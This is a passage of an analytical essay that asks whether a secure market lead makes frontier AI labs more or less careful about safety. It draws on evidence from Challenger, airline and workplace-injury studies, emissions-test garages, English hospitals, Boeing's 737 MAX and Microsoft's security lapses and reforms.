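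Their confidence rested partly on a safety record too short to justify it. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the first 24 had returned safely. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 3% on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would be $0.97^{24}$, or about 48%. At a risk of 1%, it would be about 79%. So 24 safe flights are only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 3%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

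A limit fixed in advance might stop this kind of drift, but only if the people who want to launch can't waive it. The managers should also have had to prove that flying was safe. Instead, on the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers in effect had to prove that it was unsafe.

### Drift under pressure

The engineer Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, people have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from exhaustion by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident boundary.

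People feel the first two boundaries every day, through budgets and tiredness, but may not notice the third until they cross it. Extra safeguards can make it even harder to see. If a plant has several layers of protection, a worker who skips one sees no effect because the others still hold, and somebody else may be skipping another for equally sensible local reasons. Safety campaigns move work away from the third boundary for a while, but the two pressures return when the campaign ends. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible, so people know how close they are, and to teach them how to recover when they get too close.

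Vaughan and Rasmussen both thought that an organisation can drift without being secure. Vaughan thought that what she called the culture of production played a large part in NASA's drift. NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would fly often and largely pay for itself, and years of tight budgets and full schedules had made it normal to keep flying while engineers studied a problem. Rasmussen attributed several major accidents to organisations cutting costs under aggressive competition.

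In Rasmussen's model, a secure lead should slow the drift. A lab that can lose two months and stay ahead doesn't have to push so hard for efficiency, and it can hire enough people to keep the workload bearable. Drift may therefore be worse in a lab struggling to catch up. The lead would do harm if managers relaxed their supervision, as Leibenstein would predict, because then nobody would be resisting the workers' shortcuts. The lead also doesn't free a lab from promises made to investors or customers, much as NASA's lack of a rival at home didn't free it from its flight schedule.

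### Organisations that stay wary

Some organisations go for years without a serious accident and do not seem to relax. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where small mistakes can kill people and yet rarely do. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later named five practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

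- preoccupation with failure: treating small faults as warnings and long success as a reason for suspicion
- reluctance to simplify: resisting the first convenient explanation of a problem
- sensitivity to operations: paying attention to what is happening in the actual work
- commitment to resilience: practising how to contain and recover from errors
- deference to expertise: letting the people who know most about a problem decide, whatever their rank

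In one of their examples, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent all airborne aircraft to land on shore while the crew searched, and the next day he praised the seaman in a formal ceremony. By contrast, when Thiokol's engineers warned against launching Challenger the night before the launch, their managers overruled them.

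These practices address several causes of carelessness. Preoccupation with failure counters what people learn from success, and reluctance to simplify makes it harder to explain away an anomaly. The practices also cost money. The Berkeley researchers found a great deal of training and backup, often with several people checking the same thing, which an efficiency expert might well call waste. The organisations could afford this partly because they did not have to survive in an open market. For them, security and slack seem to have supported vigilance, which roughly fits the reinvestment claim.

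But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so the research cannot show how many others used the same practices and failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned such records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the clean record suggested, and he attributed part of the success to luck. He also found that the organisations involved had reasons to play down the close calls.

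A frontier lab would also find the practices harder to apply. Carrier crews understand their technology fairly well, and they land aircraft thousands of times, so they can learn what a normal landing looks like. The number of landings also makes their record far better evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights. A lab releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, and can't always tell whether odd behaviour is a warning.

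### Which mechanisms need a lead

Only the quiet life really depends on being ahead of rivals, and managers have to feel secure enough to enjoy it. Few frontier labs can have felt that secure for long. An organisation needs money to have slack, but it doesn't need a lead, as Google showed in 2026.

Overconfidence requires a run of success, which a lead can supply, but a lab doesn't have to be first to have one. The successful airlines and trucking companies were simply more profitable than the median firm in their industry. A lab in second or third place with fast-growing revenue could become overconfident in the same way.

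Drift needs only a run without accidents, so it can happen in a leading lab or a trailing one. It depends more on how many times a lab has taken a risk without an accident than on how many years it has led. A lab that releases models every few weeks can build up such a record quickly, especially if pressure from rivals gives it a reason to accept each new anomaly. If a leading lab is careless, its lead may not be the cause. A better test would be to compare it with a lab that has released as many models without harm but has never led.

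## Evidence from other industries on profit, competition and safety

A secure lead tends to bring a frontier lab money, and it eases the pressure from rivals. These may affect safety differently, and there are too few frontier labs to separate their effects. Economists have come closer to doing this in other industries, where a firm's profits can change while its rivals stay the same, or a new rival can open nearby.

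### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines can spend money on safety measures such as more frequent maintenance, better training and newer aircraft. If they spend more on safety when they earn more, accidents should fall after profitable years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over the period.

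When an airline's profit was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its accident rate was 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, this would reduce accidents from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights, or about one fewer accident every forty years for an airline with 100,000 flights a year. Effects this small are hard to detect, and the estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. The result is therefore less likely to be explained by some airlines having good managers who kept both profits and safety high.

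Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. For the largest ones, the estimate was about zero, but too uncertain to rule out an effect of 15% in either direction. Rose also looked at incidents (hazards that did not end in an accident), which are far more common than accidents. From 1981 to 1986, an extra percentage point of profit was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but about 1% more at large ones.

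The figure for large airlines is consistent with the complacency claim, but a rise in reports could also mean better vigilance, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Rose suggests that large airlines' safety may depend less on having a good year because they can raise money more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely.

Later work on airlines mostly agrees. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, also found fewer serious accidents where operating profit was higher. Debt seemed to matter only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, had more data from the years after deregulation and again linked low profits to accidents. These findings support the reinvestment claim for airlines that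 are short of money, but they give much less reason to think that more money would make a well-funded airline safer.

According to a summary by Brigham Young University, where Peter Madsen works, his *Perils and Profits* instead found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. The study covered 133 American airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. Accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% by which profit missed or beat the target. Madsen thinks that people take risks to meet a goal that is just within reach, often without realising it. Caskey and Ozel (2017) similarly found that workplace injuries were more common at firms that only just met or beat stock analysts' forecasts.

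Accidents became less likely as airlines' profits rose well above target, which suggests that success did not make them careless. But each airline's target was based on its own recent profits, so the finding applies to unusually good years and not to lasting security. An airline that earns high profits every year will soon be close to its target again. A leading lab could be in the same position if its investors come to expect whatever growth it achieved last year.

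### Cash, debt and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied a much wider range of firms. They matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Serious injuries, which kept someone off work for at least a day, rose by 6.5%.

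Workplaces also had fewer injuries when their owners had more cash, but this link disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself at other times. They therefore studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%, with a larger effect at firms that had more debt.

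None of these events was a true experiment, and the affected firms may have differed in ways that Cohn and Wardlaw could not see. But any such difference would have to produce the same pattern in all three events, which affected largely different firms. Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found that firms with more debt broke fewer federal safety rules. Their sample was small, and a firm can cut safety spending in ways that raise injuries without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw's view, finding that safety got worse when firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed for lower costs.

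A rich company can still run a poor safety department. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time, but refinery managers have to meet their own budgets. Safety researchers at a frontier lab are similarly limited to the computing power and staff that the lab allocates to them.

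Money can also come with a reason to neglect safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. When a metal's price rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but stopping for repairs or training also costs it more in lost production. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices rose, but injuries fell when mines gained cash without the extra incentive to produce.

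In a boom, the mines chose to expand rather than reinvest in safety, although they could more easily afford to do both. A frontier lab in a growing market faces the same choice, because higher revenue can pay for more safety work, but each week of delay also costs more in lost sales. A lead makes the lab less likely to lose customers to a rival during a delay, but the lab still loses revenue by releasing later.

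### Rivals who attract customers by being lenient

In New York State, private garages do most car emissions tests, at fixed prices. A garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. The driver avoids a repair bill and may bring the garage repair work for years, while other people breathe the pollution.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

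Busy areas might simply have better-kept cars, or mechanics who learn tricks from their neighbours. Several comparisons make those explanations unlikely:

- Some garages test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department, and can't lose customers to a neighbour. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to shop around, and extra rivals had almost no effect on whether those cars passed.
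- New garages, which need customers most, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones.
- A stricter rule made the test harder to fake for cars built from 2001 onwards. Rivals raised pass rates only for the older cars.

Bennett and colleagues did not observe the cheating directly, and garages choose where to open. Even so, the comparisons together are good evidence that competition weakened the checks. This supports one premise of the reinvestment claim, that a firm has less reason to cut corners when it has fewer rivals. It doesn't show that garages with few rivals spent anything on improving their tests.

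Carmakers seem to have weighed pollution limits against profits and sales in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Chopra and Hu, who found that carmakers failed to meet European limits when compliance would use up much of their profit or annoy buyers who wanted powerful cars.

### Rivals who attract customers by being safer

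Public hospitals in England are the best example on the other side. Places with many hospitals differ from places with few, which makes it hard to tell whether competition improves hospitals. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) used electoral politics to address this problem in *The impact of competition on management quality*. Governments rarely close hospitals where they expect a tight election, so those areas have more hospitals than they otherwise would, for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run.

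Bloom and colleagues found that adding a rival hospital raised the quality of management by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. If this is right, hospitals without rivals became complacent, which led to deaths as well as wasted money. The method assumes that politics affects patients only through the number of hospitals. A government might also help politically marginal areas in other ways, but Bloom and colleagues checked for such hidden policies and did not find that they explained the result. National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, noted that the effect on management was significant only at the 10% level, and that competition can work this way only if patients can judge which hospital is better.

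Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied software flaws that appeared in several companies' products at once. Companies released patches sooner when more of their rivals shared the flaw, but also when more companies in other markets did. Companies in other markets can't take customers away, so competition for customers can't explain all of the effect. Another likely reason is that a patch from any company alerts attackers to the flaw in the others' products. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that companies also patch faster once a flaw becomes public.

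Before release, however, competition may make software less safe. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a theoretical model to compare a monopolist with two competing firms. The competitor with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in fixing them afterwards. That may suit the buyers of a word processor, but fixing an AI model after release can't undo harm that has already happened or change copies that criminals already have.

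The effect of rivalry on patches may also vary between markets. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) studied ten years of patches for web browsers, which are free and compete on quality. Companies fixed flaws faster in a more concentrated market, although this benefit shrank when one company became too dominant. Perhaps a company with many users has more to protect, until it no longer expects to lose them.

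The US government opened airlines to more competition in 1978, when it stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Rose's accident data showed no increase in risk afterwards, and in a separate review Rose found little evidence that progress on safety had slowed. Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that fatality rates were still falling after almost twenty years, though he worried about new airlines and those in financial trouble. Raghavan and Rhoades found that accidents per departure had been rising, but that measure includes accidents that cause damage and no deaths. On balance, competition did no obvious harm to safety while a strong regulator remained in place.

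### Managers protected from takeover

Managers face pressure from rivals, but also from the fear that somebody will buy the company and replace them. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law applied to companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so two factories in the same place could belong to firms with different protection.

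Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used this difference to see what managers do when they feel safer in their jobs. Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to office staff. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers preferred an easy life to running a larger company.

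This is good evidence for slowness and against expansion, but we can learn very little about safety from it. Paying staff well might help a firm keep its most experienced engineers, but never replacing old machinery might lead to more accidents. Today's frontier labs also don't seem to fit this pattern, since they are building data centres and hiring as fast as they can.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, and attributed the fall to relief from the stock market's short-term pressure. The managers were still supervised, because they now answered to one demanding owner instead of many scattered shareholders. Managers may therefore run safer workplaces when they have more time but are still watched closely.

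### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had money and only one serious rival, yet it built a passenger jet model that crashed twice within five months. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which used much less fuel than existing aircraft of its size. In the summer of 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, was about to order hundreds. Boeing gave up its plan for an all-new aircraft and offered its old 737 with new engines, because that would be quicker and cheaper.

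The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

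Boeing could have afforded to be more careful. Between 2013 and early 2019 it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares, probably enough to develop an all-new aircraft. That money went to shareholders rather than to safety or expansion. But Boeing lacked time, which a secure lead also provides. It was months behind Airbus and expected to lose more customers with every month of delay.

The 737 MAX case is therefore evidence against the idea that money alone makes a firm safe, but not against the reinvestment claim, which assumes the firm has a lead. It is also consistent with the belief that firms cut corners when they have a close rival. In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule.

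Boeing also showed signs of complacency. It assumed that pilots would respond to a wrongly activated MCAS within four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. It had decades of experience with earlier 737s and may have trusted that record too much.

A market in which Boeing had just one rival may have been an especially bad arrangement. Airbus competed closely enough to make Boeing hurry, but it was the only alternative for an airline unhappy with Boeing, and the airline would have to wait years for a plane. Customers of frontier labs can switch more easily, at least if they have not built their business around one lab's model.

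### When rivalry makes products safer

Rivalry led to better care in English hospitals and worse emissions tests in New York. Prices don't explain the difference, because neither hospitals nor garages could compete by charging less. More likely explanations are whether customers could judge the danger and whether they would suffer from it:

| Setting | Could customers judge the danger? | Who bore most of the harm? | What more rivalry did |
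|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | Partly | The patients | More patients survived |
| Software flaws | Once the flaw was public | Mainly the users | Faster patches |
| New York emissions tests | Yes | The public | Garages passed more cars that should have failed |
| American airlines after 1978 | Hardly | Passengers and crew | No clear change |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | No | Passengers and crew | Boeing hurried the design |

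Competition clearly helped only where customers could judge the danger and would suffer from it themselves. In the emissions tests, customers knew what they were getting and wanted it, because the harm fell on others. Airline passengers have good reason to care about crashes but cannot tell which aircraft is safer. This may be why airlines rarely compete openly on safety, as Savage observes in a later chapter on airline economics.

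Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in other ways. In particular, an emissions test is easier to fake than a patient's survival. Ease of faking seems to matter a great deal. For cars built from 2001 onwards, the customers were the same and the harm still fell on the public, but competition stopped raising pass rates once a stricter rule made cheating harder. If a regulator can measure safety in a way that firms can't easily fake, it may need to worry less about how many rivals they have.

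Studies found that extra cash improved safety at small airlines and heavily indebted firms, but did little for large airlines that were already financially secure. In mines, a boom that brought in more cash did more harm than good because it also made production more valuable. BP and Boeing cut spending on safety even though they were rich. A shortage of money therefore seems to make firms less safe, but beyond some point, how much money a firm has matters less than what else it could do with that money.

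### How far a frontier lab resembles these firms

A frontier lab produces several kinds of danger, and rivalry should affect each differently. A model that invents facts or deletes files harms its own users, who soon notice. The lab resembles an English hospital in this respect, so a secure lead could make it complacent about such faults. If a model helps someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never used it. Some customers would prefer fewer safeguards against such misuse, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. The lab is more like a New York garage in these cases, and a secure lead would relieve some of the pressure on it to be lenient.

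Outsiders would also find the worst harms hard to measure. Rose could count accidents, and Bloom and colleagues could count deaths, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Tests of dangerous abilities provide some evidence in advance, but labs run many of these themselves. If labs hired outside testers and could choose among several, the testers might compete for business by being lenient, as the garages did.

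Few frontier labs are poor in the way a small airline can be. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough revenue to pay easily for a large safety team. If they had promised most of that revenue to chip and data centre suppliers, they could still feel short of money, and safety work might suffer as it does at an indebted factory. But while demand keeps growing, a lab is probably more like a mine during a boom.

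The law also sets no standard for frontier labs as detailed as those for garages and airlines. A New York garage must follow the state's testing procedure, so when a lack of nearby rivals gives it less reason to cheat, it already has a proper procedure to follow. Airlines were still bound by federal safety rules after deregulation.

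## Microsoft's neglect of security and its reinvestments

Microsoft has had the kind of lead that no frontier lab has managed to keep. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cites one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%. Microsoft has also twice neglected security until attackers caused a public disaster, and then spent heavily on repairs. Its history therefore bears on both claims, especially if we ask what made the company act each time.

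### The worms of 2001

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, infected about 359,000 machines in roughly 14 hours. It got in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had published a fix for a month earlier. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September and could use any of five flaws.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed every employee to announce an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to prioritize fixing security problems over adding features. Microsoft says in *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* that attacks such as Code Red and Nimda led to the memo.

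Customers had wanted better security from Microsoft for years. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quoted an industry analyst who was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing complaints its users had long been making loudly. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. Some pressure came from inside the company. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours explaining software flaws to Gates in December 2001 and giving him a book on the subject, which Gates read within days.

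Microsoft also had a commercial reason to act. It was about to launch .NET, its big push into internet services, and Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, described the memo as the start of an all-out effort to repair the company's reputation. Code Red had also hit Microsoft in web servers, a market it did not dominate. Apache, a free rival, ran more websites, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Server customers could leave, which probably helped them get a much stronger response than desktop customers had received after years of complaints.

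### Ten weeks without new features

Microsoft then stopped work on its main product, as the reinvestment claim predicts. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a lecture slide that cites the *New York Times*, Microsoft originally planned for 7,000 programmers to stop development for February and take security training. In the end, about 8,500 people spent around ten weeks on training and on searching the existing Windows code for flaws, at a reported cost of $100 million.

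That was less than half of one percent of Microsoft's revenue that year, so money was not the obstacle. The delay was the larger sacrifice, and Microsoft's lead made it easier to accept. Geer and colleagues, who were among Microsoft's harshest critics, noticed that it had begun to delay products for security reasons and took this as proof of monopoly power, since "they and they alone no longer need to ship on time." They added that the company must have decided that its flaws threatened it more than late revenue did. Earlier, it had shipped software as soon as it could, because within days of a release too many people would be using the product for a rival to dislodge it. On this account, much of the insecurity of 2001 came from the race to become dominant, and dominance later let Microsoft delay products to fix it.

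In 2004 Microsoft made a set of procedures called the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its important products. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers take regular security training.
2. Before they write any code, they draw up a threat model, which lists the ways an attacker could misuse the design.
3. While they write it, they avoid functions known to cause flaws and run tools that search for common mistakes.
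4. Testers feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails dangerously.
5. Security specialists from outside the team review the product before release and can send it back.

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed a recent fix. Windows XP had a firewall that would have stopped it on most home computers, but Microsoft shipped XP with the firewall switched off. A year later, the company released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on and made several kinds of attack harder. To finish the update, Microsoft took engineers away from Vista, the next version of Windows. Partly for this reason, Vista reached consumers more than five years after XP, but Windows still ran on over 90% of personal computers when it arrived. A frontier AI lab probably could not survive taking five years to release a model.

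### Fewer flaws

The procedures seem to have worked. Microsoft counted 66 publicly known flaws in Vista during its first year, 45% fewer than the 119 in XP's first year. For its database software, the count over the three years after release fell from 34 to 3.

These are the company's own counts, and they depend on how hard people looked for flaws. More researchers were looking in 2007 than in 2001, so the true improvement may have been larger. But the counts leave out unreported flaws and give trivial and disastrous ones equal weight. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* found experts inside and outside Microsoft who agreed, ten years after the memo, that Windows had become significantly harder to break into.

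The first cycle supports the reinvestment claim. Microsoft gave up time and money to improve security, and its products got safer. But it had been dominant for years before it did this, and its lead was just as secure in 2000.

### Monopoly as the danger

Geer and colleagues thought Microsoft's repairs missed the main problem, which they called a monoculture, by analogy with farming. If nearly every computer runs the same system, one flaw exposes nearly all of them, and a worm that exploits it can infect almost any computer it reaches. A second computer with the same flaw is also no use as a backup.

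As a toy example of how diversity affects risk, suppose any operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets a worm disable every computer running it. With one system, there is a 10% chance of losing every computer. With two systems that each have half the market and fail independently, there is a 1% chance of losing every computer and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is 10% of computers in both cases, so splitting the market helps only if losing every computer is more than twice as bad as losing half. That is surely true of hospitals, banks and power grids.

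Their other argument was about complexity. They put Microsoft's code at four to six times the size of its competitors', assumed that complexity grows with the square of size, and concluded that its products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This was an estimate from code size, not a count of flaws, and it does not fit the later record well, since Microsoft found fewer flaws in Vista than in XP even though Vista was larger.

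The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, published the report, and critics disputed its central point. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg said that any popular system attracts attackers and that Macs had plenty of viruses when Apple had a larger market share. This is a fair objection to the idea that switching to other systems would reduce the number of attacks, but it doesn't address the risk of losing everything at once.

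CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* describes how Geer lost his job at the consulting firm @Stake after the report came out. @Stake did work for Microsoft, which denied any part in his departure, but other consultants must have noticed the risk of criticising such a large customer. If dominance discourages outside critics, it removes a check that might push a complacent firm to act. The article also covers Microsoft's 2006 announcement that Vista would arrange its code differently on each computer, so that an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. Geer felt vindicated. The change also showed that a dominant firm can create some of the missing diversity itself.

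The monoculture argument applies to a careful leader as well as a careless one. If thousands of companies build their products on one lab's model, they all inherit its faults, however much the lab spends on testing. Geer and colleagues also warned that Microsoft might use security features to lock in its customers more tightly. Such spending would be both safety reinvestment and expansion, and an outsider would struggle to tell which purpose came first.

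### The return of neglect

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that an undisclosed number of its staff were among 2,100 people laid off that week, and that the rest would move to the cloud and legal divisions.

Scott Charney, who ran the group, said he had designed the change himself and the company was no less committed to security. In Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014), he argued that the old procedures suited boxed software released every three years, and that specialists could do more good inside the teams that built the cloud. His group would continue to run the Security Development Lifecycle. The argument was sensible, and some large companies organise security that way. But he also wrote that Microsoft had security "in our DNA",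 and a company that believes this has less reason to keep checking its security. Nobody has shown that the break-up caused the later failures.

Microsoft's incentives may be a better explanation. In 2014 its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, staked the company's future on Azure, its cloud business, which was far behind Amazon's. Former employees told ProPublica that managers earned pay and promotions for releasing new features but not for fixing security flaws. The problem was worst in the Azure teams because they were under pressure to catch up. The understaffed group that handled reports of flaws received hundreds or thousands a month and looked for reasons to close cases without a fix.

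One of those cases involved Andrew Harris, who worked for Microsoft on break-ins at its most sensitive customers. Harris found a weakness in a program that let people log on once for everything they used at work. An attacker who had got into a customer's own servers could steal a key from the program, forge the digital passes it issued, and enter the customer's cloud accounts disguised as a legitimate employee. Harris proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single logon until it had a proper fix. By his account, a product manager refused because a warning would alert hackers and Microsoft could lose business, including a huge Pentagon contract. The single logon also gave Microsoft an advantage over its rival Okta. Harris left in August 2020, and within months it emerged that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which reached several federal agencies.

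Much of ProPublica's story relies on Harris, who now works for a Microsoft competitor, and on other former employees. But Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said only that several reviews had supported its assessment and that the rest of the industry had agreed with it.

Microsoft's neglect of security looks more like a company cutting corners to catch up than a leader settling into a quiet life. The teams ProPublica describes were working hard and chasing a larger rival in the cloud. Profits from Windows and Office gave Microsoft slack, which it spent on expansion.

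The SolarWinds hack might have ended Microsoft's neglect of security, but Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. That August, Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years. It was also earning billions from selling security products, so a large security budget could serve growth as easily as safety. Two years after making that promise, Microsoft had an even more embarrassing breach.

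### Storm-0558 and the Board's verdict

In May and June 2023, a group of hackers with ties to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers did it. It was written by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government.

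The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them that year after the process was involved in a large outage, and it had not finished the automatic system meant to take over. The key should have opened only personal accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had no alarm for forged passes. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using a log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers who paid for a premium service.

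Microsoft never worked out how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul." It thought the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. The decision to stop replacing keys looks like the drift that Rasmussen described, because it solved an urgent, visible problem by increasing a danger that nobody could see.

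The Board's comparison with other cloud companies is more useful for judging complacency than the breach itself. Google, Amazon and Oracle all had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its identity systems after hackers broke into it in 2009, in an attack that the industry links to Storm-0558, so it needed a shock too, but it remembered the lesson for longer. Amazon led the cloud market and still had stronger controls than Microsoft, which counts against the claim that leading makes a firm careless. The claim is more plausible for email and office software, where Microsoft was dominant and a government department could not easily leave. Microsoft was a challenger in one market and dominant in the other, and the Board's evidence doesn't show which position better explains its weak security.

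### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In his written testimony to a House committee, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) says the company expanded the initiative in January 2024 after an attack by Russian intelligence, and again in March after the Board's report. The Russian attackers had got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked a second login step.

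Smith accepted responsibility for every failing the Board had listed. He said Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that year, would add 800 posts the next, and had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. That would be about 15% of its employees. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gives the figure as 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Even if Microsoft's count is inflated, very few companies could have moved so many people without losing their market.

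In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella told staff in May 2024 to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features. He also said that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress, which in practice meant a third of the individual-performance part of their bonus. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for that year, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares, so he had much more to gain from a rising share price than from meeting security targets.

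On 20 May, weeks after setting its new priorities, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save images of the user's screen every few seconds. Researchers found that early versions stored what was on the screen in a form that malicious software could easily read. Microsoft first made the feature optional and then withdrew it for more work, and most users did not get it until April 2025. Having no close rival in desktop software must have made such a long delay easier, but a company that really put security first would have found the problem before outsiders did.

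In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, the commentator Paul Thurrott doubted that the SFI could be the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not paused development of its main products as it did in 2002. The Board had also suggested holding back new features until security was substantially better. A ten-week halt would have hurt Microsoft's business much more in 2024, when it was racing to add AI to everything it sold, than in 2002, when it had no serious rival on the desktop.

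### Results since 2024

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), published more than two and a half years after the initiative's launch, states that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their targets, three are nearly complete, and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft sets these objectives and assesses its own progress. The Board's members could not return to check because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025. One of them, Joyce (2024), had written in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations.

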